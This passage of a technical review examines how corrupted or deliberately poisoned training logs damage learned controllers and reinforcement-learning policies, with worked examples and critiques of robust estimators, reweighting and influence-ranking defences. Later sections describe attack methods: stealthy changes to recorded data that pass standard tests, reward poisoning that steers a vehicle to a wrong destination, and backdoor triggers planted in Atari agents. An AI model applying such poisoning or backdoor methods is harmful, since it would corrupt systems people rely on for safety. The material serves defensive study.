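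A cloned policy makes errors mainly in states that resemble the corrupted records. A policy trained on value estimates can make errors many steps before it reaches such a state, even where all the records are accurate, because it is steering towards a state whose value the corrupted records overstate. An auditor who checks only the records near a bad decision could miss the cause.

### A controller worked by hand

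Many controllers rest on a model of the system, and engineers call the step of estimating that model from recorded behaviour system identification. The simplest example has one number as its state:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

When the control input *u* is 0, the state is multiplied by 1.2 at each step. The designer doesn't know this factor and estimates it from 100 records logged with *u* = 0. The state goes from 1 to 1.2 in 99 of them and from 10 to 12 in the other.

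The least-squares estimate *â* minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. For this system, it is the sum of each state times the next state, divided by the sum of squared states. The clean log gives (99 × 1.2 + 10 × 12)/(99 + 100) = 238.8/199 = 1.2. The controller then applies *u* = −*âx*, which brings the state to zero in one step. For any *â*, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − *â*, so the loop is stable if *â* lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

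Now suppose the log records the large next state as −12 instead of 12, perhaps because of a sign error. The numerator becomes 118.8 − 120 = −1.2, and *â* falls to about −0.006. With an estimate this close to zero, the controller applies almost no correction, and the state grows by a factor of about 1.206 a step. After 20 steps, a disturbance of 1 has grown to 42, slightly worse than the 38 it would have reached with no controller.

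The same sign error in an ordinary record would move *â* only to 1.188, and the loop would still shrink any disturbance by a factor of about 80 at each step. Both errors corrupt 1 per cent of the log, but the records differ in leverage, which is how strongly each one affects the fitted model. Here, a record's leverage is its squared state divided by the sum of all squared states. The large record's leverage is 100/199, or about 50 per cent, while each ordinary record's is about 0.5 per cent. A fault in one random record has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the large one, whereas an adversary would always choose it.

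Limiting the values that can be recorded makes the attack much harder. Suppose all 100 states have size 1 and no recorded next state may exceed 2 in size. The most harmful change to a record is then to replace 1.2 with −2, which lowers *â* by 0.032. After 31 such changes, *â* is 0.208 and the loop is still barely stable, so the adversary must corrupt 32 of the 100 records to destabilise it. Letting the adversary also alter the states, within their limit, doesn't reduce that number.

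But the limits work only because ordinary records fill the permitted range. If 99 states were 0.1 and one were 1, every value would be within the same limits, and a sign error in the record with state 1 would do exactly as much damage as before. A developer therefore needs to know the largest leverage in the log as well as the corruption fraction. Records of extreme states, such as a skid or a glucose crash, are likely to have the highest leverage in a model of this kind, and one false record of such a state affects the controller's actions in every state.

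Another remedy is to replace least squares with the median ratio of next state to state. The log gives 99 ratios of 1.2 and one of −1.2, so the median, which has a high breakdown point, is still 1.2. But the median ignores how informative each record is. If each next state has random noise of about 0.1, the ratio is off by about 0.1 when the state is 1 and by only about 0.01 when it is 10. Least squares gives records with large states more weight because they are the most precise ones in a clean log.

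### Tampering that standard checks miss

*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) studies least squares on linear systems with random noise. In its threat model, the system runs normally and an attacker then changes the recorded states and inputs.

In one simulated system with a true input effect of 0.5, an attacker replaced the recorded inputs with unrelated random values from the same distribution. No test on the inputs alone could reveal the change, but the estimated input effect tended to zero as the log grew. A controller divides by this estimate to decide how hard to act, so an estimate of 0.01 would make a controller designed to cancel the state act 50 times too strongly. Testing whether the inputs help explain the next states does reveal the change. On 1,000 samples, the test statistic was about 233 for the clean log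 and 0.15 for the altered one. The test would also be sensible for detecting accidental errors, since a log that pairs inputs with the wrong run has the same fault.

Russo then considered an attacker who knows which tests the developer will run. The simulated system had four state variables and one input, and the log covered 500 steps. The attacker could change any record, but kept the total change within 5 per cent of the size of the data and the test statistics within 5 per cent of their clean values. The error in the estimated state dynamics averaged about 2. An error of 1 is enough to destabilise the scalar controller above, though Russo did not test a controller. Tests on the prediction errors showed no anomaly, and a check for high-leverage outliers found no difference from the clean log. An attack that limited only the size of the changes was easy to detect.

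This attack is hard to express as a corruption fraction because up to 100 per cent of the records may be wrong, yet the corruption is only 5 per cent by size. Checking for a few conspicuous records won't find it. Russo suggests watermarking or encrypting the data as possible defences.

### Exact recovery from mostly corrupted records

Results from Javad Lavaei's group at Berkeley seem to show the opposite. *Exact Recovery for System Identification With More Corrupt Data Than Clean Data* (Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple estimator can identify a linear system exactly even when most of the records are corrupt. The estimator minimises the sum of the sizes of the prediction errors, without squaring them. With a single state variable, it is certain to find the true value if the absolute values of the states add up to more in the clean records than in the corrupted ones.

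The hand-worked log passes this test, with a total of 99 for the clean records against 10 for the corrupted one. Leverage still matters, but it now grows in proportion to the size of the state rather than its square. If sign errors corrupt nine large records, the totals are 91 and 90, and the estimator is still correct. With ten, the totals are 90 and 100, and it fails.

This research can allow a majority of corrupted records because it assumes that disturbances push the real system and that the log records the resulting states accurately. For example, if a system halves its state at each step but a disturbance pushes it up to 200, the readings might be 8, 4, 200, 100, 50. Only the step from 4 to 200 is corrupt. The steps from 200 to 100 and from 100 to 50 are clean, and they carry great weight in favour of the right answer. The result is different if nothing pushed the system and the true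 readings were 8, 4, 2, 1, but a clerk typed 200 in place of 2. The log then contains two false steps, from 4 to 200 and from 200 to 1. The second has by far the most weight, so the estimate comes out at 0.005 instead of 0.5.

In the insulin log, a dose that a nurse gave but nobody recorded is a disturbance of the first kind, because the later glucose readings show its real effect. A mistyped reading is an error of the second kind. The guarantee of recovery from a mostly corrupt log doesn't cover such errors.

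Real pushes can even help recovery. If one hits a stable single-state system at every second step, half the records are corrupt, but the clean record after each push has a larger state than the next corrupted one, so the clean total is always larger. With pushes at every third step, recovery is also possible for some unstable systems, with growth factors up to about 1.6, which would include the 1.2 of the hand-worked example. When pushes arrive at random with probability *p*, Yalcin and colleagues prove recovery for any *p* below 1, given a long enough log. The required length grows roughly as 1/(1 − *p*)², so going from 50 to 90 per cent corruption multiplies it by about 25. In their simulations with five state variables, least squares never reached the true system at *p* = 0.7. At *p* = 0.001, even the robust estimator did not recover the system within 500 steps, because the system had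 hardly moved and there was little to learn from.

The theorem for random pushes also requires that the system is stable, that the timing of the pushes does not depend on the state, and that the pushes have no preferred direction. Yalcin and colleagues defend the last condition by arguing that an operator would notice a biased attack. Without that symmetry, the limit on *p* is lower. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) shows exact recovery from arbitrary pushes only when *p* is below one half.

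The most restrictive assumption is that the system has no ordinary noise. Without noise, every clean record fits the true model exactly, and a minority of pushes cannot pull the estimate away from it. With noise, the clean records scatter around the truth, and persistent pushes in a harmful direction can shift the estimate a little, as corrupted glucose readings shifted the median earlier. Kim and Lavaei (2026) prove in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* that this affects every estimator that minimises a single convex, symmetric penalty on the prediction errors, as least squares and its absolute-value alternative both do. For any attack probability above zero, some attacks stop such an estimator from converging to the true system, however long the log.

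Kim and Lavaei propose a two-stage method that first fits the absolute-value estimator, then discards the records that fit badly and applies least squares to the rest. One part of the remaining error shrinks as the log grows, and the other is proportional to the noise level times the number of records that the filter misjudges. The method therefore works best against attacks much larger than the noise. Kim and Lavaei argue that smaller attacks cannot do severe harm. That may be reasonable for pushes on a real system, but Russo's 5 per cent changes to the record badly damaged the model.

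| Result | What is corrupt | Ordinary noise | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo | recorded values, changed afterwards | yes | any record, 5% total change | large model error that standard tests miss |
| Yalcin and colleagues | the real system, by pushes with no preferred direction | none | any probability below 1 | exact recovery |
| *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* | the real system, by arbitrary pushes | none | probability below 0.5 | exact recovery |
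| Kim and Lavaei | the real system, by arbitrary pushes | yes | any probability above 0 | one-stage convex methods can fail to converge |

Guarantees that hold despite false records exist when the developer has many separate runs. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) allows an adversary to completely rewrite a fraction η of the runs, in addition to noise that is prone to extreme values. Corruption adds an error proportional to √η, which is larger when the runs cover the states poorly. The tolerable η is inversely proportional to the square of the number of state variables, so, other things being equal, a system with 20 variables tolerates a hundredth of the corrupted share that a system with two does.

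Most of these results also assume that the log contains the full state, but a hospital chart, for example, records glucose and not how much insulin is still active in the body. In *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks*, Kim and Lavaei (2025) study linear systems with such hidden variables. They prove their guarantees for an attack probability proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of state variables in the model being recovered. Doubling *k* therefore halves the share of attacked steps that the guarantees allow.

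## Experiments with random faults, and methods that repair the damage

Experiments can test milder and more ordinary errors than proofs about corrupted data, which have to cover the worst errors their assumptions allow. A researcher takes a log that yields a good controller, damages the log in a known way, retrains the controller on it and compares the new controller with the original. Most of these studies use simulated robots, because a simulator can score the retrained controller on the task itself and nobody gets hurt if it fails.

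### Noise in 30 per cent of the transitions

Later experiments followed the design that Yang and colleagues used in 2023. The team took logs of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper) from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Each log came from an algorithm that was still learning the task, so it mixes clumsy runs with competent ones. The team picked 30 per cent of the transitions at random and altered one element of each. If the element was a state, action or next state, they added noise of up to one standard deviation in either direction, independently for each variable. If it was a reward, they replaced it with a random value between −30 and 30, because small errors in rewards tend to have little effect.

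They then trained several methods on the damaged logs and ran the resulting policies in an undamaged simulator. A policy scores 0 if it does no better than random actions and 100 if it matches an expert. The table averages the scores over the three robots. Its last column gives the average drop in score compared with training on clean logs, and its last row shows the method Yang and colleagues propose.

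| Method | State noise | Action noise | Wrong rewards | Next-state noise | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 61.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 42.3% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 31.2% |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 17.0% |

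The 0.4 per cent loss for behaviour cloning understates how much corrupted data can harm it. Cloning ignores rewards and next states, so for half of its scores the log was effectively undamaged. In the other half, gains cancel losses. State noise cut the Walker2d score from 16.0 to 9.6, a loss of 40 per cent, while the Hopper score rose slightly. The noise was also easy to average out, because a cloned policy that minimises squared error approximates the average logged action, and errors that fall equally on both sides leave that average unchanged. An insulin pump that always delivers less than it records would shift the average. Cloning also had a low score to begin with, because it copies the clumsy runs along with the good ones.

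EDAC and MSG each train an ensemble of *Q* functions and lower the estimated value of an action when the members disagree about it. Both were leading methods on clean logs, but both lost more than 60 per cent of their scores in these experiments. EDAC's loss depended on which element of the data was corrupted. With noisy actions it scored 77 on average and slightly higher than the expert on Hopper, but with noisy states or next states it scored about as badly as choosing actions at random. On Walker2d, corrupting 10 per cent of states, rewards or next states hurt both methods badly.

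Conservative Q-learning, which Desman and colleagues used for GLUCOSE, also did poorly with noisy next states. GLUCOSE might not do as badly, because its discount factor of 0.67 makes errors in future value fade within hours, whereas implicit Q-learning, for example, used 0.99 in these experiments.

Implicit Q-learning held up better than the other existing reinforcement learning methods, with two exceptions. Next-state noise reduced its Hopper score to 1.3. State noise did less harm, but implicit Q-learning still scored only 21 on HalfCheetah, compared with 42 under noisy actions or wrong rewards.

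### Why a wrong next state does so much damage

Implicit Q-learning fits *Q*(*s*, *a*) to a target, which is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A wrong reward changes only the reward term, but a wrong next state can replace the value of a robot in mid-stride with the value of one that is about to fall.

Yang and colleagues checked this by collecting 2,048 targets after training. Wrong rewards barely changed the distribution of the targets. Noisy next states gave it heavy tails, meaning extreme values were far more common than under a normal curve. Heavier tails generally went with lower returns. The method fits *Q* by least squares, so extreme targets skew its estimates, just as one mistyped glucose reading skews a mean.

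The method is more robust to other errors because its policy copies logged actions, each weighted by exp(3*A*), where *A* is the action's estimated advantage over what is usual in that state. An action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, and one with −0.5 gets 0.22. A wrong value estimate can therefore make the policy favour a bad action from the log, but not an action absent from it.

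Robust implicit Q-learning replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which for an error *x* is *x*²/(2δ) when |*x*| ≤ δ and |*x*| − δ/2 otherwise. A target's influence on the estimate therefore stops growing once the error reaches δ, whereas under squared error it grows without limit.

Suppose ten records share the same state and action. Nine have a target of 50, and the tenth has a target of −400 because its next state is wrong. Least squares gives the average of the targets, which is 5. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 49.9.

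Now suppose the tenth record is accurate, and this action really does end in a crash one time in ten. The correct estimate is then 5, but the Huber loss still gives 49.9. With δ = 500 it would give 5, but a false record would then have its full effect too. Whatever δ is, the loss treats a false crash the same way as a real one. Yang and colleagues prove that Huber regression finds the right values despite heavy tails if δ is suitable and the errors average out to zero. False crashes all lower the estimate, so their errors don't average out to zero.

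Normalisation, one of the two simpler changes, rescales every state variable by its mean and standard deviation so that variables with large values don't dominate the fit. Earlier researchers found that this made little difference on clean logs, but it helped with all four kinds of corruption.

The last change concerns how the method combines several *Q* functions. The original trains two and uses the lower estimate. Since the two tend to disagree more about corrupted records, this acts as a penalty on them, and it helped in most settings. With noisy next states, however, always taking the lower of two unstable estimates drove the values down until they ran away to large negative numbers. The robust version trains three or five *Q* functions and uses a low quantile instead of the minimum. (*Q* functions also tend to disagree where data are scarce, so accurate records of rare states can attract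 the same penalty.)

Together the three changes raised the average score from 43.6 to 60.0. Most of the gain came under next-state noise, where the Walker2d score rose from 17.7 to 78.2 and the Hopper score from 1.3 to 51.5. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four elements at once, at 20 per cent each, removing the Huber loss did more harm than removing either of the other changes.

Some of the gain may not carry over to practice, because Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings and chose a different one for nearly every robot and kind of corruption. A developer usually doesn't know which element of a log is wrong, and may have no accurate simulator for comparing settings.

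### Good policies from wrong rewards

Wrong rewards sometimes do no harm. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced every reward in the Hopper logs with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. Policies trained on these logs often did much better than cloning, and a few did better than policies trained on the true rewards. The policies trained on altered rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although nothing in those rewards encouraged that. The researchers found the same effect with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

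Their explanation combines the pessimism of offline algorithms with the way people collect data. These algorithms usually assume that anything missing from the log is bad. Hopper's task is to move forward without falling, and the recording stops when it falls. Suppose a full run lasts 100 steps, every logged reward is zero, and the algorithm counts each unlogged step as −1. A run that ends in a fall at step 10 is worth −90, and a full run is worth 0. The algorithm therefore learns to stay upright without any information about the goal, and in these logs the longest runs also tend to move forward well. Misleading rewards, unlike zero rewards, also encourage falling, so the pessimism must be strong enough to outweigh them.

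Li, Misra and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a good policy from a log with wrong rewards under three main conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, the log must cover the best policy, and the log must have a favourable bias, meaning that every policy that stays within its states and actions and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. The learned policy will then rarely leave the states in the log, so it is safe if the log contains only safe states.

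An insulin log doesn't fit this description. Some patients in the GLUCOSE data had readings below 70, and a patient's chart normally continues after a low reading, so a policy can stay within the log and still let glucose fall too low. The bias can also be unfavourable, and then even the correct reward may not lead to good behaviour. For example, if a log stops when a patient recovers enough to leave intensive care, the short runs are the good ones, and a pessimistic algorithm will learn to avoid discharge unless the developer marks it as a good ending.

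The result is also limited to errors in rewards. If the log contained a false next state, a robot that fell could appear to carry on, which would remove the penalty for falling.

This finding makes the table above harder to interpret, since a high score on a log with wrong rewards may result from how the logged runs end rather than from the algorithm. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, to show how much a benchmark score depends on the reward. They also find that a broader log can make a policy more sensitive to wrong rewards, because more kinds of behaviour fall within the log. A developer who narrows a log to reduce this sensitivity loses some of the protection that broad coverage provides in Zhang and colleagues' bounds.

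### Fine-tuning robots on faulty demonstrations

Many robot developers now fine-tune a large pretrained policy on demonstrations of the task they need. Ordinary fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning that gives every record the same weight. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) measured how faulty demonstrations affect this kind of fine-tuning.

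They measured corruption by the share of trajectories affected, and introduced three kinds of fault. They added noise to the actions in 30 per cent of trajectories to imitate an unsteady operator, shortened 25 per cent to between 40 and 70 per cent of their length, and gave 20 per cent the wrong written instruction. In a final test they combined all three faults. If they chose the trajectories for each fault independently, about 58 per cent of the trajectories in that test had at least one.

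The policies were tested on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (40 manipulation tasks) and RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks). Policies given ordinary fine-tuning on clean demonstrations succeeded in 98.3 per cent of trials on LIBERO and 54.2 per cent on RoboCasa. The table shows how far each fault lowered the success rate, in percentage points.

| Fault | LIBERO, ordinary | LIBERO, reweighted | RoboCasa, ordinary | RoboCasa, reweighted |
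|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened runs | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Wrong instructions | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| All three faults | 12.9 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

Noisy actions alone cost 5.1 points on LIBERO with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4 with reweighting.

The drop in success rate on LIBERO looks smaller, but the increase in failures is serious. Under all three faults, the failure rate of ordinary fine-tuning rose more than eightfold, from 1.7 to 14.6 per cent. With reweighting, it rose from 2.2 to 9.0 per cent.

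Shortened runs did more harm than wrong instructions on both benchmarks, and more than noisy actions on LIBERO, although all their remaining values were correct. If the runs were of similar length, the cuts removed about 11 per cent of all recorded steps. But the missing steps all came from the ends of runs, where the robot finishes the task. An audit that checks only the accuracy of the recorded values would miss this fault.

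The reweighting method needs no rewards. For each short sequence of recorded actions, it takes the camera image that followed and mixes it with images from other moments. A small network, the scorer, then tries to identify the image that followed the actions. The easier this is, the more weight the sequence gets in training. It is easy when the actions had a clear and recognisable effect, and hard when the recorded actions don't fit what happened next.

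Suppose there are 100 candidate images, so a blind guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right. The weight is the ratio of the scorer's probability to that of a blind guess, raised to the power 1/β and limited to between 0.25 and 4. With β = 1.5, the default value at the start of training, a probability of 1 per cent gives a weight of 1. A probability of 10 per cent would give 4.6, which the limit reduces to 4, and 0.1 per cent would give 0.22, which the limit raises to 0.25. A faulty sequence therefore keeps at least a sixteenth of the weight of any other sequence, which may partly explain why reweighting only halves the loss.

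Weighting records this way could make a robot worse at recovering from mistakes, even if its average success rate rises. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list such recoveries among the lower-quality behaviour that their method is meant to give less weight, but a cloned controller depends on them to get back on course.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also tested the method on three physical robots, using human demonstrations with no added faults. When each robot had its own policy, reweighting raised the average success rate on 12 tasks from 60.8 to 67.1 per cent. With 240 trials per method, this difference could easily be due to chance. When a single policy was trained on data from all three robots and both simulators, reweighting raised the rate from 50.0 to 63.8 per cent, which is much harder to attribute to chance. These demonstrations differed in quality and in the type of robot, so the result is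 evidence about mixed data more than about wrong records.

### Weighting runs by similarity to a verified set

A developer who can vouch for some of the runs can use them to weight the training data. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) train a network, the discriminator, to distinguish a verified set of runs from the rest of the log. If the discriminator gives a run a probability *d* of belonging to the verified set, that run gets a weight of *d*/(1 − *d*) in behaviour cloning, kept between 0.001 and 2.

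Suppose half the runs in the log are corrupt and look nothing like the clean ones. A clean run is then twice as common in the verified set as in the log, so *d* is 2/3 and the weight is 2. A corrupt run gets a weight close to 0.001 and hardly affects training. Pandian and Baheri prove a bound on the method's imitation error that doesn't depend on the corruption fraction ε, as long as the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − ε). Their limit is 2, so the bound holds when up to 50 per cent of trajectories are corrupt.

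In simulations, the weighted method kept over 80 per cent of its clean performance when up to 60 per cent of trajectories were corrupt. Ordinary cloning's performance fell by about 8 per cent for every 10 per cent of corruption. When there was little corruption in the states, the weighted method sometimes did 3 to 7 per cent worse than the best alternative.

Some of the results are hard to explain. On HalfCheetah, the method kept a return above 10,000 even when every run in the log had noisy actions, while ordinary cloning fell to about 2,500. Such a log has no clean runs for the method to favour, and the theorem no longer applies. Ordinary cloning also lost 40 to 50 per cent when Pandian and Baheri shuffled the next states. Cloning doesn't use the next states, so shuffling them shouldn't affect it unless the shuffling changed the states as well. Until someone repeats the experiments, the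 figures for heavy corruption deserve less trust than those for moderate corruption.

Reversed rewards shouldn't affect cloning either, yet the weighted method kept only 80 to 90 per cent of its performance on two of the robots. The discriminator takes the whole trajectory as input, including the rewards, so it may have rejected runs whose actions were good.

The verified set was also large, at 20 per cent of the expert trajectories. The same share of the GLUCOSE training data would be more than 1,000 patients, and someone would have to check their charts by hand.

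A smaller verified set may miss rare events. If a hospital verified 20 randomly chosen charts from data like GLUCOSE's, where 7.6 per cent of patients had a reading below 70, the chance that none contained such a reading would be about one in five. The discriminator could then learn to treat low glucose as a sign of an unverified chart, and the method would give the least weight to the patients whose data it most needs. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing verified runs that include every critical situation, but the set would then no longer be the random sample of clean runs that the theorem requires.

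### Ranking records by their influence

Without a verified set, a developer can try to identify the records that push the controller towards unsafe behaviour. The direct way is to remove each record in turn and retrain. An influence function avoids the retraining. It estimates the effect of removing a record by combining how strongly the record affects the trained model's parameters with how strongly those parameters affect a chosen outcome.

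In the controller example worked by hand earlier, one false record among 100 changed the estimated growth factor from 1.2 to about −0.006. To first order, a record's influence on this estimate is its state times its prediction error, divided by the sum of squared states. This is 10 × (−11.94)/199, or −0.6, for the false record and about 0.006 for each ordinary record. The approximation correctly ranks the false record first, with about 99 times the influence of any other, but it predicts that removing the record would raise the estimate by only 0.6. The actual increase would be 1.2. Influence functions assume that a record makes only a small difference, and they are least accurate for the records with the most leverage.

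*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to neural-network controllers cloned from demonstrations. It averages three scores for each demonstration. The first estimates the demonstration's effect on constraint violations during a test run. The second estimates its effect on imitation error, giving more weight to early steps because their errors have longer to compound. The third also accounts for how much the system amplifies a disturbance, which requires a model of the system.

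They trained controllers for six simulated systems on 100 demonstrations each, 5 to 20 of them faulty, and checked whether the faulty ones ranked highest. The table shows the probability that a faulty demonstration ranks above a sound one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance is 0.5. Each entry is the mean over only three random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| System | 5% faulty | 10% faulty | 15% faulty | 20% faulty |
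|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.45 ± 0.15 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Pendulum | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.53 ± 0.20 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |
| LunarLander | 0.67 ± 0.20 | 0.67 ± 0.20 | 0.55 ± 0.25 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |
| Quadrotor | 0.40 ± 0.35 | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.47 |
| Building heating and cooling | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.73 ± 0.25 | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.75 ± 0.25 |

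The scores are mostly better than those of a standard influence function, but several are near or below chance. They do not rise or fall steadily with the share of faulty demonstrations. As the share increases from 10 to 15 per cent, the Pendulum score falls from perfect to almost random, while the Quadrotor score rises from 0.67 to perfect. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that heavier corruption distorts the estimate of how the parameters respond, which might explain the Pendulum result but not the Quadrotor result.

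The entries of 0.67 ± 0.47 are the most worrying. Three seeds give exactly these numbers if two of them rank the demonstrations perfectly and the third ranks every faulty one below every sound one. In the third, if 20 of 100 demonstrations were faulty, a developer who removed the 30 highest-ranked would discard only sound ones and raise the faulty share from 20 to 29 per cent.

Removing the top 30 demonstrations caught between 12 and 20 of the 20 faulty ones, depending on the system, where random removal would catch about 6. The Quadrotor count of 20 out of 20 doesn't match its average of 0.67 in the table and may describe one of the better seeds. For LunarLander, 8 of the remaining 70 demonstrations were faulty, or about 11 per cent. The method is therefore useful for deciding which records a person should check first, but it can't prove that the remaining records are clean.

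### Measuring collisions instead of return

*Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) reports collisions, which are closer to what a safety case needs. A control barrier function is a formula that limits a robot's actions so that the robot stays in a safe region. The function's parameters determine how cautious the robot is. A neural network learns from simulated encounters with obstacles to predict how dangerous each parameter setting would be, and the robot uses the least cautious settings that the network predicts are safe.

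One repair method ranks the training records by how much each appears to increase the network's errors in the most dangerous quarter of test cases, then removes the top 10 per cent and retrains the network. With a single obstacle, this made no difference in 20 runs. In a layout with 16 obstacles, the robot had three collisions before the removal and none after it.

This result comes from one layout, and the comparison behind it is doubtful. The original network trained on 1,050 records, and the one described as having 10 per cent removed trained on 661. The record counts for all the reduced networks fit a starting set of 735, so they seem to have started from different data than the original. Removing 5 per cent of the records cut the prediction error from 4.39 to 2.94, and removing two or three times as many cut it only to about 2.8. This suggests much of the improvement came from some other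 difference between the networks. The ranking also marked about 81 per cent of the records as harmful, which is hard to believe of a log that nobody had deliberately corrupted.

Their theorem is more useful than the experiment because it gives developers a limit on prediction error to aim for when cleaning the data, which a higher average return does not. If a controller that knows the true danger of each setting keeps a safety margin of at least *m*, the learned controller is also safe as long as its largest prediction error is below *m* divided by the product of two constants. That product is about 5.4 for this robot, so with a margin of 10, the guarantee requires every error to be below about 1.9. The network's average error was 2.8 even after the removal, so the theorem would not guarantee safety at that margin.

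### What average return leaves out

Random noise tends to do little damage in the situations that most affect the average return. If it corrupts 30 per cent of transitions, a situation with 100 records will almost certainly keep a majority of correct ones. A situation with only five records has about a 16 per cent chance of losing its majority, but it contributes so little to the average return that the score would hardly change.

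Many real faults don't fall at random. The GLUCOSE training log has about 125,000 hourly transitions. If glucose was dangerously low in 100 of them and the meter was wrong each time, only 0.08 per cent of the log would be corrupted, but it would contain no correct record of dangerously low glucose. A controller could pass a test with 30 per cent random noise and still fail completely on this log.

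The tests are also too short to find rare failures. Yang and colleagues ran each policy for at most 40 runs of 1,000 steps. A dangerous situation that comes up once in 100,000 steps would have about a one in three chance of appearing in those runs. If it appeared once and ruined the run, the average return would fall by 2.5 per cent. That would be hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds, which was 15 points or more for implicit Q-learning on Hopper in most of the tests. Even success in all 2,000 LIBERO episodes would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.15 per cent.

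A better experiment would corrupt the records of one critical situation, start every test run in that situation, and count the violations. For an insulin controller, the test could use 3,000 simulated patients whose glucose is just above 70 and falling. If none went below 70, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that the simulated controller fails in fewer than one such case in 1,000. Developers should also look at the records that a repair method weights least, since a correct record of a rare emergency can look much like an error.

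## Experiments with deliberately chosen corruption

Deliberately chosen errors can do far more damage than the same number of random ones. Suppose 10,000 entries in a log of a million insulin doses, or 1 per cent, are wrong by one unit. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, most of them cancel out, and the net error is typically about 100 units. If someone makes every error too high, the net error is 10,000 units, and the average logged dose shifts 100 times as far.

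An attacker can also choose to corrupt the most influential records. In the controller example worked by hand earlier, one of the 100 records had half the total leverage, and corrupting that record alone destabilised the system. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to learned value estimates. Its attack concentrates changes on "leverage points" rather than spreading small changes evenly over the log. Leverage points are the transitions where the value estimate differs most from the logged reward plus the value of the next state.

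With a backdoor, the attacker can leave ordinary performance almost intact. The trigger is usually something that clean records never contain, such as a coloured patch in the corner of a camera image. Suppose 1,000 of a million logged driving steps contain the patch, and all 1,000 show the car accelerating. Only 0.1 per cent of the log is corrupt, but no clean record contains a patch, so nothing in the log contradicts the false ones. The policy can learn to accelerate whenever the patch appears and still drive normally the rest of the time. (Accidents could have a similar effect. If the cars from one depot have both a scratched camera lens and a faulty brake sensor, a policy could learn to brake differently whenever it sees the scratch.)

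### Redirecting a vehicle by changing rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of poisoning in batch learning, an older name for learning from a fixed log. It assumes that the attacker sees the whole log and knows exactly how the learner will use it, but can change only the rewards. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. The learner estimates a model of the system from the log and then computes the best policy for that model.

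In one experiment, a simulated vehicle was supposed to learn from a log of 400 transitions to drive to the centre of a plane and stop there. The attacker changed 10 of the 400 rewards (2.5 per cent), which made the learned controller drive to a point one unit away from the centre instead. The changes added up to 5.44, or about 0.26 per cent of the combined size of all the rewards in the log. In a simulated maze, changing a single reward sent the agent through two cells that each carried a 10-point penalty.

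This kind of attack has no trigger, so the controller behaves wrongly all the time. Anyone who watched the vehicle on a test drive would see it stop in the wrong place. But a developer who tests only on the log might not notice, because the altered rewards also make the wrong destination look right.

Ma and colleagues also prove how much the attacker has to change. For a learner that keeps a table of states and actions, the smallest total change in the rewards lies between

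½(1 − γ)Δ*m* and ½(1 + γ)Δ*T*.

Here γ is the discount factor, *T* is the number of transitions in the log, and *m* is the number of times the rarest state-action pair appears in it. Δ measures how much worse the attacker's policy looks than the best one on the clean log. If γ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and *m* = 100, the changes to the rewards must add up to at least 5. If no reward can change by more than 1, the attacker has to corrupt at least five records.

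Both limits grow with the size of the log. If the developer collects ten times as much data in the same proportions, the attacker has to make ten times as much change, which is the same share of the log as before. More clean data therefore helps against this attack in that the attacker needs access to more records.

### Backdoors in reinforcement learning

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that learned six Atari video games. The agents learned from live play rather than from a log, and the attacker could interfere during training. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the screen. Corrupting 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent) made an agent take the attacker's chosen action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present.

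The damage appeared only when the patch was on screen. Without it, backdoored agents playing Breakout lasted between 621 and 741 steps on average before losing a life, compared with 613 for an ordinary agent. With the patch, the backdoored agents lasted between 20 and 26 steps, and the ordinary agent lasted 723. Attacks needed more corrupted states if they caused random actions instead of a chosen one, or if they used smaller patches. The games have only a few possible actions at each step, and Kiourti and colleagues didn't test controllers with continuous outputs such as a steering angle.

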